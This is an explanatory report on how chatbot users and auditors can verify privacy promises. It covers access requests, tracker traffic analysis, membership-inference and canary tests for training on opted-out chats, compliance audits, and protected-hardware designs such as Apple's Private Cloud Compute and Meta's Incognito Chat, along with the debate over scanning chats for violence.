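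A user who asks the company for a copy of her data can compare the reply with the privacy policy. If the policy lists IP addresses, device details and approximate location, but the reply contains only chats, either the reply is incomplete or the company no longer has the rest. A match doesn't independently confirm either document, because the same company wrote both.

For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), researchers asked 300 ChatGPT users to request their data from OpenAI under their right of access and donate the results. The files covered profile details, conversations with the time and model used, shared chats, the answers people had rated, and uploaded or generated files. The researchers' description doesn't mention safety scores or records of human review, but they were studying how people use ChatGPT and weren't checking whether OpenAI's responses to the requests were complete.

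Requests about training data have gone worse. In August 2024 Dincer, a law lecturer at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote to California's privacy regulator on behalf of researchers at three universities. They had asked seven companies for any personal data used to develop or train their AI models. The replies were as follows:

| Company | Reply | Data disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Pointed to order history, privacy policy and account data portal | None |
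| Anthropic | Confirmed receipt and said it would respond | None |
| Google | Confirmed receipt | None |
| Inflection AI | Pointed to its privacy policy, then told the researcher to type an export command to its chatbot | None |
| Meta | Asked for examples or screenshots of its AI revealing the person's data | None |
| Microsoft | Sent two files after further identity checks | Product usage and search queries |
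| OpenAI | Sent automated instructions for exporting, deleting and correcting data | None |

Microsoft's files had unexplained columns, some of them empty, and the researchers couldn't tell whether any of the data had been used for training. Meta's demand is the hardest to defend, because people must find their own data in the model before the company will look for it. The researchers were campaigning for clearer rules, and in their letter they asked the regulator to confirm that Californian law covers training data at all, so the companies may have doubted that they owed an answer. The researchers did not learn from their requests whether the models contained their data.

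Regulators can question a company about a user's complaint. In June 2023, a person in the Netherlands asked OpenAI for a copy of all personal data it had used to train any model, and later complained about the answer. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), the privacy regulator wrote to OpenAI in September 2024, and OpenAI replied that its training data had no index by person. It could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but this wouldn't find everything about someone. It had searched for the complainant's address and found nothing. OpenAI promised to filter that person's verified details out of future training and not to train on content from the account.

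The regulator closed the case because the complainant didn't respond to its last letter. Its record doesn't mention any search by the regulator itself, so the result relies on OpenAI's own account. An email address is also a poor search term for chats because OpenAI tries to mask email addresses before training. A search for the address could find nothing even if the masked chat was in the training data. Maria would do better to request a search for "the only vet in Westerholm".

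The Vienna-based privacy group noyb reviewed access requests across many industries in *Digital Omnibus reality check* (2026). It counted 121 requests connected with its GDPR cases since 2018, with no more than two complaints per company. Going by its percentages, about 20 received a satisfactory reply, 65 an incomplete one and 36 none. These figures probably make companies look worse than they are, because people go to noyb when something has gone wrong. *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses* (2025) found the process satisfactory at nearly all of the major online services it examined. But it also compared replies from 2018 and 2023 and found that Amazon and Apple had left data out of the earlier ones. Repeating a request after a few years can therefore reveal missing data that nobody could have noticed at the time.

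Enforcing the right of access can take years. After five and a half years, Austria's regulator ordered YouTube to answer an access request properly, according to noyb (2025). noyb filed a complaint against OpenAI in April 2024, partly over access to data. OpenAI replied to the complainant that June, but the reply was apparently still incomplete, according to noyb's timeline of the case, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. The case passed to Ireland and was still pending 19 months after the complaint.

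Companies can also refuse abusive requests. In March 2026 the EU's highest court ruled that even a person's first request may be abusive if they make it solely to claim compensation, according to the Maltese regulator (IDPC, 2026). The ruling should pose little risk to someone who wants to know whether a company deleted a blood test.

### Watching what leaves the browser

Traffic analysis records what a website or app sends from the user's own device, so unlike exports and access requests, it doesn't depend on the company's answers. Browsers have a developer panel that lists a page's network requests. Maria could open it, ask her question and search the list for "ferritin". If the word appears in a request to an advertising company, she has direct evidence that the company received it. If it doesn't appear, the site may still have sent it in compressed or encoded form, so researchers decode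 the traffic before searching it.

Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Conversations*, typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 chatbots. Seventeen sent information to at least one outside company, and 15 sent the chat's web address or identifier. Three smaller services, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, sent readable text from both the question and the answer to Microsoft Clarity. Clarity is a session replay tool, which records a page so its owner can see how people use it. All three services named some outside recipients in their privacy policies but left out Clarity.

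Some chatbots also share data with companies that aren't advertisers. Mistral's chatbot and Claude loaded a customer support tool from Intercom, which received the user's name and email address even if the user never opened the tool. On Claude, the tool also received the page title, which included a keyword from the question. Jazlan and colleagues found that Claude's policy listed a broad set of the outside companies on its site, so a careful reader could have learned about much of this sharing.

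In May 2026 *Penny for Your Prompts* tested 42 chatbots, including 17 for health, law or education. It found that 21 passed conversation titles to tracking companies, and nine passed on the exact prompt. The specialised services were no more careful than the general ones, and some health chatbots passed on a message about anxiety and poor sleep. AI Lawyer sent the title of a conversation and the user's email address to Meta and ByteDance in the same request.

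Much of this seems to be accidental. Tracking software commonly reads the title of a web page, which on a shopping site might be "Men's Running Shoes". Chatbots often give each conversation its own page, titled with a summary of the question, so the same software collects the summary. All nine general chatbots that the researchers examined more closely leaked the title when the user reopened an earlier chat. On one of them, Writesonic, deleting a chat sent its title to Google Analytics.

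ChatGPT and Grok also passed on conversation titles during the study, but both had removed the trackers before the researchers submitted their paper. Another service, TheLawGPT, changed its tracker's configuration after the researchers reported the leak. Few other checks get problems fixed so quickly, probably because a company can't easily dispute a recording of its own website.

Jazlan and colleagues saw no content or identity reach an outside company in any temporary chat, though they sent only one prompt per service. Companies present these modes mainly as controls on storage, training and personalisation, so users who choose one may be getting protection from trackers without knowing it.

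A traffic recording that shows no leak is weaker evidence than one that shows a leak. In April, Jazlan and colleagues found neither an email address nor words from the prompt in DeepSeek's traffic, but a month later the larger study found that ByteDance received the email address and chat titles. DeepSeek may have changed its site, or the larger study may have caught more because it tested more actions. Both studies covered only websites, and the larger one was run from the eastern United States with all cookies accepted, so a user in Germany who refuses cookies might encounter fewer trackers.

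Users and outsiders can't record what happens to data after it reaches the chatbot company. ChatGPT sent analytics data to a chatgpt.com address in a format associated with Datadog, a monitoring service, but a recording of that traffic can't show whether OpenAI passed any of the data on. Gemini and Meta AI contacted no outside companies, but their owners run two of the world's largest advertising businesses, and a traffic recording can't show whether those businesses use the data.

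### Archives of changing promises

To hold a company to its promise, a user must know what it promised. OpenAI's help page on data controls shows how long ago OpenAI updated it, but not what changed. Terms archives track such changes with software that regularly fetches policies, saves each version and marks the differences.

Open Terms Archive recorded Anthropic's change to its training rules in August 2025. Wheeler noted there that the same update added device location to the data Anthropic collects automatically, which users could easily have missed beside the news about training. Comparing versions of a policy can show that a company weakened a promise, and when, but not whether the company kept the promise in either version. An archive may also miss help pages, which often contain the most specific promises, so it makes sense to save a copy of the relevant page on the day of opting out.

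### Why an opt-out is hard to test

Maria can't reliably test her opt-out by asking a new model, "What is the ferritin level of the vet in Westerholm?" An answer of "9" could come from the chatbot's memory of her earlier chats, the web or a guess. If the model can't answer, she has learned almost nothing, because a model can be trained on a chat and still be unable to repeat it.

Researchers use a more sensitive method called membership inference. They examine how the model responds to a particular text to try to tell whether it was in the training data. The tester usually measures the model's loss, which is low when the model predicts each word of the text well. If the loss is below a set threshold, the tester concludes that the company trained on the text.

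It is hard to choose a threshold for these tests that avoids falsely accusing companies. The false-positive rate is the share of texts outside the training data that a test wrongly flags. Suppose a company wrongly trains on 1 in 1,000 opted-out chats, and a tester checks 100,000 of them. Even if the test catches all 100 violations, a false-positive rate of 1% produces 999 false alarms, so about nine in ten accusations are wrong. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) therefore argues that researchers should judge these tests at false-positive rates of 0.1% or less. Most earlier methods did poorly by that standard.

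Their own method was ten times as powerful at low false-positive rates. But the strongest methods require the tester to train extra reference models for comparison. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) explains that an auditor who has only a single deployed model can't do this. For a leading chatbot, each comparison model could cost as much as the original.

The tests have more trouble with texts that resemble training data. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) reports that the tests often flagged examples that closely resembled training data but were not part of it. Many people ask whether a low ferritin value is dangerous, so a model trained on their questions might also predict Maria's question easily without having trained on it.

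Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, make a more basic objection. To know how often a test is wrong, the tester needs to know how the model would have behaved if it had not been trained on the text. Nobody outside the company can retrain the model to find out, so testers use substitutes, such as comparing the text with others that appeared after the model's training data ended. But newer texts can be harder for a model to predict simply because they mention newer events. In experiments without such differences in the data, current methods largely fail.

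Testing other texts can also give a misleading error rate. Suppose that half of all possible training runs without Maria's chat would, by luck, produce a model with a low loss on that chat. A test that treats low loss as proof of training would then wrongly conclude, half the time, that the model was trained on her chat. But if the tester tried it on 1,000 other chats, none of which had a low loss, the test would appear never to be wrong.

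Her real details don't make a good test either. If she compared the model's loss on "my ferritin came back at 9" with its loss on the same sentence with other values, the loss might be lowest for 9 simply because people who ask "Is that dangerous?" tend to have low values.

### One random code out of 1,000

Zhang and colleagues propose a test that avoids these problems. It uses a random canary that carries no useful information. For Maria, it would work like this:

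1. She makes a list of 1,000 random codes of the same length and lets a random number generator pick one.
2. She types that code into a chat on an account with training turned off. She gives no feedback on the chat and never uses the code anywhere else.
3. When the company releases a model that could have trained on the chat, someone measures the model's loss on all 1,000 codes in the same sentence and ranks them from lowest to highest.
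4. If her code ranks first, she treats this as evidence that the company trained on it.

If the company never used the chat, the model knows nothing about her choice. It may still prefer some codes to others, but only one can rank first, and the chance that she happened to pick that one is 1 in 1,000. In general, if she decides in advance to count any rank up to k as a hit among N codes,

false-positive rate ≤ k / N

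She doesn't need to know anything else about the training data or train a second model. To convince a judge, she would have to prove that she picked the code at random beforehand, for example by leaving the list and her choice with a notary.

If the company honoured the opt-out, a code would still have a 1-in-1,000 chance of ranking first, which is different from the chance that the company is innocent given that the code ranked first. If 1,000 people ran the test on a company that honoured every opt-out, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of them got rank 1. If Maria planted two independent codes from separate lists, the chance of both ranking first by coincidence would be one in a million.

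A poor rank is weak evidence that the company kept its promise. In OpenAI's canary experiments, codes in the user's message left little trace in the model, and Maria's code would be in her message because she has to type it. If she asked the chatbot to invent a code instead, the choice would no longer be random. A filter might also mistake the code for a password and mask it before training.

Differential privacy would make the test weaker still, so a company that protects individual chats well also makes it harder to prove that it used them. Under the bound in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (2023), any such test on a model trained with ε = 1 would have a true-positive rate at most 2.7 times its false-positive rate. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would miss at least 99.7% of violations.

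Zhang and colleagues also accept two other kinds of proof, but neither suits Maria. The first is getting a model to reproduce a long private passage, which it can rarely do from a single chat. The second is a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the wording. It is detectable if it covers as little as 5% of the training text, but that is still far more than one person writes.

Consumer chatbots don't provide even the access that the canary test needs. The tester has to supply a text and receive the probability of every token in it, while a chat app returns only the model's reply. Asking the chatbot which code looks most familiar is no substitute. Companies have reasons to withhold the probabilities, which can help competitors copy a model and attackers extract its training data. Companies also change models often, so Maria might not know which one to test.

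A company could let an auditor run the test without giving everyone this access. Suppose the auditor opened 400 ordinary-looking accounts, turned training off on half of them and planted a different random code in each. If the company obeyed the opt-outs, the ranks of those 200 codes would average about 500, and chance alone would push the average below 450 only about once in 150 tests. The codes from the other accounts would act as a control, and if they didn't rank better than average either, the test would be too weak to show anything. Pooling the ranks can reveal traces too faint to see in a single chat.

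### What audits and certificates cover

Business customers usually ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm examines a company's controls under an American reporting standard. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often three to twelve months. Every SOC 2 report covers security, but privacy and confidentiality are optional, so a company can truthfully advertise a SOC 2 report that didn't assess its privacy promises.

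ISO/IEC 27701 is an international standard for managing personal data. To certify a company, auditors check whether it has assigned responsibility for privacy, assessed the risks, and set up and followed procedures for tasks such as deletion. The certificate covers only the parts of the business within its stated scope, which may leave out the consumer app. The certificate isn't in itself an approved certification under the GDPR.

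Both kinds of audit can find problems users can't see, such as former employees who still have access to chats or a deletion program that has stopped running. They are more likely to miss rare failures, because auditors usually check samples. If a company mishandles 1% of deletion requests and the auditor examines 25, there is a 78% chance that all 25 look fine. The auditor may also follow a request only as far as the main database, in which case a clean result doesn't cover de-identified training copies.

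A SOC 2 report can include a section listing the auditor's tests and any exceptions, which would answer many of these questions. But companies typically share the full report only with business customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. For someone like Maria, a badge on a website is reasonable evidence that the company takes security seriously, but weak evidence that her opt-out works.

### Inspections, lawsuits and leaks

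Regulators can investigate much further because the GDPR lets them demand information, carry out audits, and obtain access to a company's premises, its equipment and the personal data it holds. An inspector could read the code that is supposed to exclude opted-out chats, or choose a hundred opted-out accounts and search the training files for sentences from their chats. That search would be the best practical test of an opt-out, provided the inspector could still recognise the chats after masking.

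Regulators don't always use these powers. When European authorities investigated ChatGPT, their joint task force drew up a common list of questions, according to The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT*. A company's answers to such questions are more reliable than a help page because lying in them carries a legal risk. But the answers can still be wrong, because the company may not know that one of its programs ignores a setting.

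Lawsuits can force a company to produce internal documents and give evidence under oath, as the copyright case against OpenAI has shown. But the lawyers choose what to ask for, and in a copyright case they may ask about newspaper articles rather than opt-outs.

Leaks are unpredictable but can be very revealing. The public learned only from leaked documents that OpenAI's reviewers on Project Lily saw summaries of users' memories. A data breach could similarly expose a failed deletion if a user found a chat they had deleted years earlier among the stolen files. The absence of leaks is poor evidence that the controls work, since employees may be loyal, afraid, or unaware of what happens in other departments.

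### What remains a matter of trust

| Promise | Best check available today | What the user still has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The company saved the opt-out | Reading back the settings | That the training programs obey it |
| A deleted chat is gone | Exports before and after deletion | Deletion from backups and of unlinked copies |
| The company discloses the data it holds | Access request, compared with the policy | That it searched everywhere |
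| Chats don't go to trackers | Traffic analysis | What the company's servers pass on |
| The terms are the same as before | Terms archive | That the company follows them |
| Opted-out chats stay out of training | Regulator's inspection | Nearly everything, unless an inspector looks |
| Reviewers don't see names | Inspection or leak | How often the filter fails |
| Nobody re-identifies the chats | Inspection of access logs | What people do with chats they have read |

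A broken promise about trackers would probably harm Maria more than one about training. Trackers may send her question to an advertiser together with her email address, but she or a researcher can detect this with a browser. She has almost no way of finding out if a company breaks its promise about training.

Promises about what employees and contractors will do are the hardest to verify. A log can show that a contractor opened Maria's chat at 10:14, but not that the contractor grew up near Westerholm and recognised her. Remote attestation gives a user's device cryptographic evidence of the software a server is running. It can help here only if the company designs the service so that no employee or contractor needs to read the chat.

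## Can a chatbot be built so that its operator cannot read or keep the chats?

This is largely possible. A model that runs on the user's own device needs no operator, and Apple and Meta have built servers that answer requests without giving their staff a way to read or store them. These servers depend on special hardware, and researchers with physical access to the machine have broken some hardware of this kind. Unreadable chats also make it harder for a company to notice someone using its chatbot to plan violence.

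A chatbot's model has to work on readable text, because methods for computing on encrypted data don't scale to large language models, according to Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security firm's assessment of Apple's system. So some computer must hold Maria Keller's question about her ferritin unencrypted, and her privacy depends on whose computer it is and who can look inside it.

### Four designs

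| Design | Who can tell the chat is Maria's | Who can read it while the model answers | Who can read it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model on her device | Only Maria | Only Maria | Anyone who gets into her device |
| Relay to another company's model | The relay company | The relay company and the model provider | The model provider, until it deletes its copy |
| History encrypted with her key | The chatbot company | The chatbot company | Only Maria |
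| Protected server hardware | Nobody, if a separate relay hides her address | Nobody, if the hardware holds | Nobody, unless Maria saves it |

The table assumes that Maria doesn't name herself in the chat and that each company's software works as described.

A model on the user's own device gives the strongest protection, because the question never leaves it. But phones have limited memory and battery power, so Apple runs small tasks on the device and sends harder ones to its servers. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) traced which tasks a Mac handled itself and which it sent to the servers. The Mac proofread and rewrote text locally, but used the servers to summarise text or draft email replies. The software made this choice without telling the user, and no setting restricted it to the local model.

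A relay passes questions to someone else's model. DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai relays them to models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which see DuckDuckGo's IP address instead of Maria's. These companies still read the question, so they can identify her if she writes "I'm Maria Keller". DuckDuckGo's contracts limit what they may do with the text, but she can't check that they comply. Pham and colleagues showed that a provider can sometimes link a relayed chat to a person's earlier ones by its content.

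Proton, the Swiss company behind Proton Mail, uses a different design for its assistant Lumo. It encrypts the stored chat history with a key that only the user can unlock, so a thief or a court that obtained the history could not read it. The model still needs the plain text to answer, and it runs on servers that Proton controls, so Maria has to trust Proton not to copy her question while the model processes it. If she loses her key and cannot recover it, she also loses her history.

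Protected hardware is designed to protect chats while a server processes them. A trusted execution environment is a part of the server that encrypts its memory and blocks access by the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and by the company's administrators. Remote attestation lets Maria's phone check what software is running inside before sending anything.

### One request to Apple's servers

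Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the system that the company introduced in 2024 for tasks too large for its devices. If Maria asks her iPhone to summarise her lab report, the request goes through these steps:

1. The phone obtains tokens that prove it may use the service. Apple signs them without seeing them, rather like signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. It can later recognise its signature but can't tell which phone asked for it.
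2. The phone contacts Apple through a relay that another company runs. The relay sees Maria's IP address but can't read the request, while Apple's servers receive the request without the address. Apple's system offers the phone a small group of servers, called nodes, that are likely to be free.
3. Each node supplies a signed statement with its public encryption key and a measurement of its software. A measurement is a short fingerprint calculated from the whole program, and changing a single character of the program produces a different one.
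4. The phone checks that Apple has certified the node's hardware and that the measurement matches an entry in a public log. If either check fails, it sends that node nothing.
5. The phone encrypts the request so that only the nodes that passed can open it. The machines that route it can't read it.
6. A node decrypts the request, runs the model and returns the summary. It then deletes the data. It also recycles the memory it used from time to time, and throws away its disk encryption keys at every restart, so that anything a fault had written to the disk becomes unreadable.

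Apple can add entries to the log but can't remove one without others noticing. It promises to publish the software behind each entry within 90 days, so a version that secretly copied chats could run for up to 90 days before outsiders could examine it. That version would still leave permanent evidence in the log. The operator of an ordinary chatbot could add such copying and later remove it without leaving any trace that users could find.

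Attestation shows which software is running, but someone still has to read that software to determine whether it is harmless. Apple publishes the finished programs but only part of the source code. Dittmar and colleagues point out that outsiders can't rebuild the programs from source to confirm that the two match.

Apple also tries to stop an attacker who has taken over one node from targeting a particular user. Suppose there were 10,000 nodes and each phone encrypted its request for ten of them. The attacker's node could then decrypt about one request in 1,000, but the attacker couldn't steer Maria's request to that node.

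### What outsiders found in Apple's system

Dittmar and colleagues reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices and confirmed that it used the published protocol, but found that the tokens didn't work quite as Apple described. The phone derives each single-use token from a longer-lived token and a random value, and the node that answers a request receives all three. Anyone who controlled that node could work out which of its requests came from the same phone. This doesn't directly reveal whose phone it is, but one request may mention a vet and another Westerholm, and such details could together help identify the owner.

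Apple's servers also accepted the same "one-time" token two to five times, accepted tokens from a different Mac, and didn't check the signature on the longer-lived token. These faults weaken Apple's control over who uses the service more than they expose anyone's text. Apple thanked the researchers and clarified its documentation, but didn't change the protocol or add the missing checks.

The researchers found no sign that earlier requests affected later answers. That fits Apple's promise to store nothing, though a server could save requests without using them in its answers.

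Trail of Bits called the design exceptional but objected that Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. Apple makes the chips, certifies them, writes the software and decides what the phone accepts. A user can detect Apple running unlisted software only if Apple's own chip reports it accurately.

In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, where it runs on Intel processors and NVIDIA graphics chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that attestation relies on at least two independent manufacturers for any part that could leak data if tampered with. A single stolen or misused key should therefore not be enough to fake an attestation. Apple also keeps a public record of every Google machine in the system, and only software Apple has approved can run on those machines. But the design now depends on more companies and more kinds of hardware, each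 of which may have its own flaws.

Apple introduced these protections gradually during a summer preview, so early users may not have had all of them. It has kept its own servers running alongside Google's and planned an updated security guide for later in 2026, according to InfoQ (2026). In July it added a notice that appears before certain features send a prompt to Google Cloud (Chawake, 2026, *Apple just added a Google Cloud warning for your iPhone's AI features*). This partly addresses the complaint that users couldn't tell when a request left their phone.

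### Google, Meta and Confer

Three other companies have built similar systems, but only two of them offer a general chatbot.

| System | What people use it for | Protected hardware | Chat history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Siri and other Apple Intelligence features | Apple chips; Intel and NVIDIA chips at Google | None on these servers |
| Google's Private AI Compute | Suggestions and recording summaries on Pixel phones | AMD-based protection and Google's own AI chips | None on these servers |
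| Meta's Private Processing | Incognito Chat with Meta AI, message summaries, writing help | AMD and NVIDIA chips | Disappears when the user leaves the chat |
| Confer | A general chatbot | Protected virtual machines | Saved, encrypted with the user's key |

Google launched its system in November 2025 and said that not even Google could access the data, according to The Hacker News (2025). Google's *Private AI Compute* names two uses on Pixel phones: Magic Cue, which suggests relevant information, and the Recorder app, which summarises transcripts. An ordinary chat in the Gemini app still follows the storage and review rules described earlier, though someone reading about the technology could easily assume that it covers all of Gemini.

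Meta announced Incognito Chat on 13 May 2026 for WhatsApp and its Meta AI app. The design closely follows Apple's. A request passes through a relay run by the internet company Fastly, the phone checks the server's software against a public log, and the server keeps nothing after answering. In *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, Christakis and Swire (2026) call this the closest available equivalent to end-to-end encryption for a chatbot. When two people exchange end-to-end encrypted messages, only their devices can read the text. With Incognito Chat, one of the devices is a server in Meta's data centre, so the user also depends on the chip makers, the relay and the software.

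Unlike an ordinary temporary chat, an Incognito Chat never reaches Meta's regular systems in readable form. If a court ordered Meta to keep deleted chats, as one ordered OpenAI to do in 2025, there would be nothing to preserve on Meta's protected servers. Meta would have to change the servers' software before they could save any chats.

Confer comes from Moxie Marlinspike, who created the encrypted messenger Signal. It combines two of the four designs by running the model on protected hardware and storing the chat history encrypted with a key held on the user's devices. With Confer, Maria could return to her ferritin question next month, which Incognito Chat doesn't allow.

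### Audits and attacks

Outside audits are worth having because they have found serious faults. Christakis and Swire summarise two reviews of Meta's system. The security firm Trail of Bits reported 28 issues, eight of them severe. In one, the unprotected part of a server could give the protected part a false description of the machine's hardware and use this to read its memory. Meta fixed all eight before the system went into use. NCC Group, another security firm, spent 115 working days on the message summary feature and confirmed from the source code that the feature stored nothing. It warned that users are anonymous only as long as Meta and the relay company don't combine what they know. NCC Group's review predates Incognito Chat.

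NCC Group also reviewed the overall design of Google's system, then studied selected parts more closely (*Public Report*, 2025). It reported limits to its coverage of several parts, including attestation, the relay and the public log. According to the news aggregator Particle News, NCC Group found that the timing of traffic through the relay could leak information, and that faults in attestation could let someone disrupt the service. Google was working on both problems.

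The chips themselves are a harder problem. Christakis and Swire cite *TEE.fail*, in which Chuang, Seto and colleagues attacked current server processors from Intel and AMD. The attack required physical access to the server, control of its operating system and less than $1,000 of equipment. The researchers put a small circuit board between the processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted data passing between them. These processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way, so the researchers could use the repetitions to recover secret keys, including the keys that sign attestations. With an attestation key, an attacker can make an ordinary computer pass for a protected one.

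Intel and AMD replied that they don't design these products to withstand physical attacks of this kind. That may satisfy a bank that rents a server and mainly fears hackers on the internet, but it is less reassuring for a chatbot user, because the operator that the design is meant to shut out has the easiest physical access to the server.

To account for physical attacks, Apple photographs the components of its own servers in high resolution, fits a tamper switch and has an outside observer monitor the checks when the servers reach the data centre. *TEE.fail* didn't test Apple's chips, but Apple's expansion into Google's data centres relies partly on Intel chips. The two independent manufacturers and the public hardware record matter most in those data centres.

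So "cannot read" is too strong. A company that wanted to read chats on protected servers would have to sabotage its own machines, probably with help from several employees, while at an ordinary chatbot company one administrator with the right password might be enough. Protected servers are therefore a large improvement for Maria, even if the hardware isn't perfect.

### What no design hides

None of these designs removes a name or town that Maria types, which matters most with a relay. Even with protected hardware, the company may learn that someone sent a request and when.

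An assistant's operator cannot control information once it has been sent to another service. The Siri in iOS 27 can draw on a user's messages and emails (Ahmed, 2026, *How Much Of Your Personal Data Can iOS 27's New Siri Actually See?*), but Apple has no control over an email that Siri sends to Maria's clinic. Meta says that web searches from Incognito Chat aren't linked to the user's identity, and it lets people turn the searches off. But a search for "ferritin 9 vet Westerholm" would still identify her.

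The user's device is another weak point. A partner who knows Maria's passcode can read a saved chat, and malicious software can record her typing before the phone encrypts it. The user also has to trust the chat app, because attestation covers the server but not the app. A bad update could send a copy of the question elsewhere. On a website, the trackers described earlier can do this without anyone intending it. PPC Land reports a case in which displaying a map could pass on the user's whole prompt, although the map needed only a place or its coordinates.

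### The Sealed Mode proposal

Apple and Meta chose where to use protected hardware, but Theodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, wants every chatbot company to offer at least one protected mode for sensitive subjects. He makes the proposal in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, a study comparing ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. He collected their policies, help pages, settings and on-screen warnings between 1 and 23 February 2026. He didn't inspect the companies' systems, and where their documents were unclear, he reported that as a finding.

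His main conclusion is that users' privacy depends on promises that the companies can reword or override. He suggests starting with a clearly labelled health mode. In *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, Christakis lists six protections that would apply by default:

- no training on the chats, with narrow safety exceptions set in advance
- a separate memory, which the user can view and delete
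- no advertising in the chats or based on them
- short storage and rapid deletion
- human access only in defined cases that auditors can check
- tight limits on staff access, with logs that nobody can alter and regular outside reviews

Unlike a temporary chat, this mode could remember Maria's earlier blood tests without letting the information reach her other chats. Some evidence suggests that people want such limits. In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey that he cites, 45% of more than 2,000 American adults said chatbot companies should never store health information.

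A company could meet all six points on the list with ordinary servers by restricting and logging staff access. It could still read the chats, so users would again have to trust it. The full study also recommends encryption and, where feasible, protected hardware, which would make some of the promises checkable. Christakis also wants independent checks, and considers options from voluntary certificates to an official seal from data protection authorities.

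If the company can see that Maria opened a separate health mode, it can also infer that she probably has a health question. A sealed mode for all subjects would avoid this but would cost more to run.

Christakis and Swire judge that Meta's system meets or exceeds most of the proposal. Meta's public documents don't mention advertising, so they infer from the design that Meta can't use these chats to choose ads. The system allows no memory, which goes further than the proposal. For someone with a long-term illness, that makes the chatbot more private but less useful.

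### Weaker models, missing features and price

Private systems have often used weaker models. Dittmar and colleagues gave the model on Apple's servers a standard multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview beat it by 16.7 to 22.8 per cent, depending on how they asked the questions. On a harder exam, Apple's model sometimes gave several answers to a health question or reasoned in circles without answering.

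But they finished testing in March 2026, and Apple announced new models in June. These draw on Google's Gemini technology, and the new Siri uses NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, according to Stan (2026) in *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC*. Meta runs its Muse Spark model on protected servers. A strong model can therefore run on protected hardware, though a model small enough for a phone will probably remain weaker than the best ones.

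Missing features are a more lasting drawback. Incognito Chat handles only text, so Maria couldn't upload a photo of her lab report. It also doesn't keep the conversation after she leaves. Confer keeps a history that its operator can't read, but this is harder to build and leaves the user responsible for the key.

Companies also lose information. Apple left out the general logs and remote access tools that engineers normally use to find faults. Meta can't train on protected chats, so Christakis and Swire expect it to rely on public, licensed and artificial text and on chats that users choose to report. If Meta's model often confused two units for ferritin, the company might take longer to notice.

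Someone has to pay for the extra engineering. Apple includes its system in the price of its devices, and Meta can subsidise a free service with its advertising business. Confer has no device sales or advertising to draw on, and at its launch it offered 20 free messages a day and charged about $35 a month for unlimited use, compared with $20 for the standard paid ChatGPT plan.

### Should anyone be able to spot dangerous chats?

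Companies that keep chats argue that they need some of them to prevent serious harm. Anthropic justified its 30-day retention rule this way, on the grounds that some attacks become visible only across many requests. A server that deletes each request after answering it can't compare them. A company that can read chats can also alert the police. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, victims' families and others sued OpenAI, which had not referred the attacker's conversations to the police.

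Some lawmakers want more monitoring. A California Assembly bill analysis describes a requirement that companion chatbots, which people use for company or emotional support, detect when a user expresses a crisis. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, New Mexico's attorney general argued in a consumer protection case against Meta that WhatsApp's encryption limited the company's ability to act on reports of abuse.

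Privacy advocates reply that unreadable chats can still have safeguards. Meta runs classifiers inside the protected hardware, where they can block a harmful answer without reporting it to Meta. The model can direct a suicidal user to a helpline, and the system can temporarily block someone who keeps trying to get around its rules. Christakis and Swire add that police have other evidence, such as location records, device data and cloud backups. They think a government that wants companies to keep chats readable must show that the benefit justifies exposing everyone else.

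This reply is strong partly because of the number of innocent people affected. Suppose one chat in a million reveals a real plan for violence, and a classifier catches 95% of these while wrongly flagging 0.1% of all other chats. In a billion chats, it would find 950 real plans and flag about a million harmless conversations. Staff would read roughly a thousand innocent chats for each real plan found, many of them from novelists, worried parents and people in distress. *Between 988 and 911*, a report listed by the Social Science Research Council, proposes a narrower rule under which companies would refer only credible, specific and imminent threats to the police, after human review, and would have no general duty to monitor.

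Safeguards inside the hardware can stop a chatbot from helping a user plan an attack, but they still can't replace a referral, because they can't warn anyone about him. In an encrypted chat between two people, the recipient can report a threat, whereas a user talking to an AI is the only person present and is unlikely to report himself. Christakis acknowledges that a company can't step in to prevent harm if it can't see the conversation.

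Companies may also want unreadable chats to limit their legal liability. Lawsuits against them often depend on what they knew or should have known, and a company that can't read a chat knows less about it. Christakis and Swire suggest judging such companies on how they design and test their safeguards. That makes sense, but outsiders would have to test the safeguards before something goes wrong, because there will be no record of the conversation afterwards.

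The operator would miss fewer warnings if unreadable chats were optional rather than standard. Someone who plans an attack carefully can already use a downloaded model that no company monitors, and someone who gives little thought to privacy would probably stay in the ordinary chat. But few people change their settings, so most people with a question like Maria's would also stay in chats the operator can read.

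## What have privacy regulators found, and what have they ordered?

Regulators have most often found that companies began training before they had settled the legal grounds for it or properly told people about it. Regulators have ordered clearer notices, objection forms, age checks and sometimes deletion. In March 2026, a court overturned the best-known European penalty, Italy's €15 million fine against OpenAI, ruling that Italy had no power to impose it. No European authority appears to have made a final decision on whether a company may train on private chats unless the user objects.

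### No valid legal basis for training

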